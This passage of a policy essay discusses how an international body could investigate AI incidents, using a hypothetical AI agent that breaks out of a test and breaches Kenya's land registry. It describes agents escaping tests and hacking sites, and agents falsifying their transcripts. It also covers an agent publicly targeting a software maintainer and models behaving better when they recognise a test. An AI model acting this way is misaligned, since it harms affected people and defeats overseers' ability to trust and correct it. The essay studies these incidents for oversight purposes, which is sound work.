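6. Does containing the incident take more than one country?
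7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

If the answer to question 3 is yes, the assessor escalates the incident immediately, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Otherwise, the assessor escalates it only if its severity is at least 4 and it has spread across borders. Lesser incidents may still justify an alert to other governments, and the assessor discards the rest.

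The registry case meets criterion 3 because the company lost control of its agent. But an assessor in Nairobi could not answer even the first question, since only the company knows that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most AI incidents first and have the least incentive to report them.

The researchers tried their criteria on ten actual or alleged incidents. They escalated five, assigned an alert to two and discarded three. They immediately escalated a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude for espionage. They assigned only an alert to the case of an agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer for rejecting its code. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

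This test is more useful for finding where the criteria are hard to apply than for measuring their accuracy, because the researchers chose the incidents and made the judgements themselves, without an independent list of right answers. Two of the five escalations were also debatable on the researchers' own scale, because neither incident reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The researchers escalated them only by adding many small harms together. One incident involved sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, and the other involved psychological harm to chatbot users.

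Gomez and colleagues also found four weaknesses in the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, as both stood in April 2026. One is that most of the rules apply only once harm has occurred, but a developer may never learn what a thief did with a stolen model. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case. Another is that the AI rules treat incidents one at a time, so an assessor who followed them could miss a connection between an agent's visit to a statistics site in one country and a break-in in another.

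Some thresholds, such as an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, are too vague to apply quickly. Others are very high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the Kenyan registry falls far below both figures. The EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms set much lower thresholds, including an outage of more than 24 hours and a loss of more than €100,000, both of which the registry would exceed.

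Rules written for sudden events do not suit ongoing harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that required escalating every such case would be useless. The researchers suggest reporting when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud, but that requires developers to agree on what to count.

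Better criteria also need data. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. An international body should therefore accept reports from victims and outsiders as well as from developers.

### Notice, preservation and entry

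The table sets out what investigators would need in the Kenyan case after someone has raised the alarm.

| Step | What investigators need | Who could refuse | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Times, systems affected, model used, a contact | Developer or its government | Logs from the victim and the cloud company |
| Preservation | Logs, weights, instructions, test software, staff messages | Developer or cloud company | A court order in the home country |
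| Entry | Agreed terms on searching and secrecy | Developer or host government | Former employees, records held abroad |
| Re-running the model | The exact version and a sealed copy of the test | Developer, host government or victim | A similar public model, which is weaker evidence |
| Attribution | The agent's reasoning and the managers' decisions | Developer, by withholding them | Agreement between independent records |
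| Publication | Control of the final text | Anyone to whom the terms give a veto | A list of what is missing |
| Reply | A deadline in a law or contract | Developer | Questions from a regulator or large customer |

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states adopted a convention requiring countries to promptly tell others if a release of radioactive material might affect them. No such treaty covers AI. In this case, the company might decide that the damage fell below every legal threshold and tell nobody. If it told only the US government, officials might keep the matter secret because the agent had used an unknown software flaw.

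A useful first notice could be short and marked as provisional. Kenya would need the times, the server addresses, any passwords the agent had taken and the name of someone to call. The company could explain the causes later. Kenya would also need specialists to act on the notice. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

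Companies routinely delete logs and replace models, so they would need to preserve both within hours, without waiting for everyone to agree on an investigation. Investigators would want the transcripts, network records, model weights, instructions, scoring software and safety settings, along with the staff messages about whether to continue the test. Storage cost would be a poor reason to refuse, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable disk.

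The company could keep all this material on its own premises and give outsiders only a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even a single character. Investigators could then detect tampering after the first day without seeing any trade secrets that day. Hashes would not reveal whether an agent had falsified its transcript before the company froze it, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. To check for that, investigators would have to compare the transcript with the cloud company's records and the registry's.

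To enter the company, investigators would need an agreement with it and probably with both governments. METR's terms with OpenAI are a useful starting point because they show what to change. Investigators would need to choose the dates, search the records instead of receiving a selection, and interview managers as well as researchers. In return, they could agree to work in a secure room, leave the model weights there, and keep software flaws secret until engineers had fixed them. The terms should name someone other than the company to settle disputes over cuts to the report.

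Even a company willing to let investigators in might be legally unable to do so. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, which may need a licence. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. An international fact-finding team is neither, but few companies would want to rely on that distinction. A team could reduce these problems by including citizens of the host country, much as air accident investigations include experts from the country that built the aircraft.

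### Re-running the model

AI investigators may be able to repeat a test with exactly the same model, whereas air accident investigators cannot repeat a crash with the same aircraft. They could change one condition at a time to learn why the agent left the test. This would be their best chance of separating the model's tendencies from the company's mistakes.

One repetition would prove little because an agent can behave differently each time it gets the same instructions. Suppose the agent breaks out in 5 percent of runs. The chance of seeing at least one breakout in 20 runs is

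1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

In 100 runs it is more than 99 percent. Suppose investigators run the original test 200 times and the agent breaks out 20 times. They then give it a permitted way to report that it cannot finish the task, and it breaks out in 4 of another 200 runs. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one in a thousand comparisons. The investigators could reasonably conclude that the design of the test had contributed to the breakouts.

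A result with no breakouts is harder to interpret. If an agent never breaks out in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, a company running 1,200 agents should expect about 12 breakouts. The model might also recognise the repetition as a test and behave better than it did the first time.

Investigators would need an isolated copy of the land registry as well as the model, or the agent would have nothing realistic to attack. Kenya might hesitate to supply one because it would expose the registry's weaknesses and people's property records. Made-up records would protect privacy, but the copy would have to keep the weaknesses to reproduce the incident. The company could object that the model is too dangerous to run again, and its government could object to foreigners studying a model that is good at hacking. OpenAI did not let METR run the research prototype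 involved in the Hugging Face breach. Investigators could choose the conditions and have an independent evaluator run the model on the company's computers, but they would have to trust that the company had loaded the right version. Hashes of the weights from the first day would help them check.

### Attribution, publication and reply

Investigators could establish that a particular model had entered the registry and still not know who was at fault. The test engineers might have left a connection open, a manager might have ignored an alert, or Kenya's registry might have postponed a security update. The report should address each possibility separately. A missing update would not excuse the company, but Kenya would still need to install it.

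Holding the United States responsible would require different evidence. A state is not usually responsible for what a private company does unless it directed or controlled the company's conduct. But it has a duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights. The ICJ stated this principle in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, and governments disagree about how far it applies to computer networks. If American officials had known that the agent was loose and done nothing, Kenya could at least argue that the United States had breached this duty. A notice to Washington might therefore have legal as well as practical consequences, which gives officials a reason not to want one.

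The company and both governments should have a limited time to correct errors in a draft, so that they can't delay publication indefinitely. They should not be able to veto the conclusions. The investigators could give regulators a fuller version and publish one without personal data or instructions for repeating the attack. The public version should still list every refused request, as the WHO's advisory group did in its report on the origins of COVID-19.

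Investigators without enforcement power would need someone else to require developers to reply to their recommendations. Governments could agree to make developers in their territory answer each recommendation within 90 days, or a large customer could put the same condition in a contract. If a developer claimed to have fixed the problem, investigators could repeat the test a year later. The result would be much better evidence of changed conduct than a letter accepting the recommendation.

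### Laws that could give a finding force

The EU's AI Act gives outside investigators the most extensive powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through a technical connection or its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that withholds information or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By October the EU had asked all the major AI companies about their safety and security measures, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

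An international report on the Kenyan incident could prompt such a request. The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the UN's, which can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission could appoint members of the international team as its own evaluators. The developer would then have to give them access, though EU confidentiality rules would limit what they could publish.

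But the company would have two good objections. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it addresses risks in the EU, not in Kenya. The AI Office could reply that the company sells a closely related model in Europe. Whether the company had to report the incident is also debatable. Under the Act, serious harm to property is reportable, but disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable only if it is serious and irreversible, and the registry reopened after six days. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches more directly and gives companies five days to report them.

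California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Gomez and colleagues found that a company must report an incident without confirmed harm only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must also increase the risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if an evaluation was designed to provoke it. If the agent in the Kenyan case had merely found an open connection, the company might have nothing to report.

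An outside finding could still be useful in California. The public can report incidents to the emergency office, and state law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Investigators who showed that a company had broken its own framework would give the state's attorney general the basis for a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $60 million precaution in the earlier cost model. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so foreign investigators could not get them that way.

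New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An international investigation's findings could help show that a company had failed to report an incident or had described its safeguards falsely, but the law does not create an independent investigator for incidents abroad. Illinois legislators have taken up frontier AI in SB 315. No American state can grant foreign investigators a right of entry by treaty, because the federal government controls foreign relations. Congress could also override state laws. Common Dreams mentions one bill, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, that critics consider aimed more at limiting AI regulation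 than at regulating AI.

At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Investigators could send their findings to the auditor, but the accord does not oblige the company to publish the auditor's answer or admit a foreign team. The accord may have some indirect force because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public. If investigators found that a company lacked controls it had advertised, the FTC could use the finding as a lead and demand the documents itself.

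### The proposals of 2026

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, the Institute for Law & AI lawyers who want a federal investigator for AI incidents, have tried to address the industry's likely objections. Common Dreams reports that their agency would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and would have to limit it to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once. The proposed agency could also work with outside experts such as METR.

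This proposal would solve the largest problem in the Kenyan case, which is getting access to the evidence in California. But an American agency would answer to American politicians, and Kenya might not believe a report that cleared an American company. Congress could let affected countries send a representative to see the evidence and comment on the draft. If narrow triggers confined the agency to one incident, it might also be unable to ask about earlier warnings, such as those in May and June before the July breach at Hugging Face.

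In 2023, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a proposal for an international panel on AI safety modelled on the IPCC. Such a panel would not investigate incidents. It would help governments understand the science, and the UN Panel now does much of that work.

Finland and Norway took a different approach in September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and explore an international institution for standards and verification. The 22 original signatures came from leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, with both Finland's president and prime minister signing, though some press reports counted 22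 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the total had reached 21 countries and the Commission by the next day.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. The call leaves governments to negotiate which capabilities would trigger a meeting and what verification would involve. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is useful on access, because nuclear inspectors also work under agreements with governments. But inspectors can measure uranium and compare the amount with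 a country's records, while nobody can yet measure an AI model's tendency to break out of a test with similar confidence.

The breaches also led to a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Gill told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that AI models hacking into websites had prompted it. He added that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier (Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). The organisers did not intend to negotiate binding rules. Xinhua reported that the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Such investment could eventually give Kenya the specialists to investigate its own registry, but it would not give them access to an office in California.

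Guterres went further at the summit, asking governments to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He did not say whether the overseers could demand records. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the request. Governments could take it up at a General Assembly meeting planned for 15 December.

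The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which Washington announced on 25 September after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Secrecy may help here, because officials can share an embarrassing fact quickly. But Kenya would have no right to hear what they said, and the public would not hear it either, so customers and insurers could not act on it.

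Some companies support parts of these plans. The Straits Times reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in October for mandatory incident reporting, while OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned that regulation needed a balance. A reporting duty is easier for a company to accept than an investigation because the company still writes the report.

### Whether the host government would agree

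Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so these two governments could block most investigations by refusing investigators entry. The United States has objected even to the UN Panel, which cannot conduct investigations. Before the vote on the Panel's members in February, the US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would not accept international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

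China has been friendlier to the idea in public. At the February vote, Uruguay spoke for China and a large group of developing countries in favour of comprehensive international frameworks. But this support does not mean China would open its laboratories to investigators. It withheld much of the raw data that WHO experts wanted on the origins of COVID-19.

People who want a body that cannot impose penalties can argue that these governments would never accept any other kind. A government risks less by admitting investigators who can only publish their findings. Once it has cooperated over a minor incident, it may find it easier to cooperate over a serious one. The investigators would also gain experience and develop working methods before a serious incident.

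The American objection to the UN Panel weakens this argument. The United States opposed the Panel even though it has almost no powers, so giving up penalties may be necessary to win American consent but is not enough. The United States has accepted much more intrusive inspections when it had something to gain. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit private American chemical plants, and officials can get a warrant if the owner refuses. Congress let the president block inspections that threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. In return for accepting inspections, the United States got the right to have other countries' plants inspected. An AI agreement that let Americans examine a Chinese developer after a breach might interest Washington more than a UN body that it saw as aimed at American companies.

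The opposing worry is that a weak body would give governments and companies an excuse to do nothing. A government could answer demands for regulation by pointing to the investigators while refusing to let them in. A company could admit them after a harmless incident, cite their visit in its publicity, and turn them away after a worse one. The commission for investigating violations of the laws of war waited 26 years for its first case, and during that time states could say that the procedure existed.

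This danger is greatest when investigators need the host's permission to begin. If Kenya's invitation were enough to start an investigation, the team could begin with the registry's logs and the cloud company's records, publish what it found and name whoever refused to provide the rest. The United States could still keep the team out of California, but it could not prevent a report. Governments that wanted such a body could create one without waiting for the United States or China. The signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, where American developers have customers.

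Those governments could also make cooperation with investigators a condition of selling AI services to public agencies. A developer that did not want to lose those contracts might then ask Washington to let the investigators in. The United States might instead threaten tariffs, as Trump has done over other countries' rules for American technology companies, and a small country could not resist for long on its own. Countries that adopted a joint rule would be harder to punish, but only if they applied it even to companies whose models their own ministries used every day.
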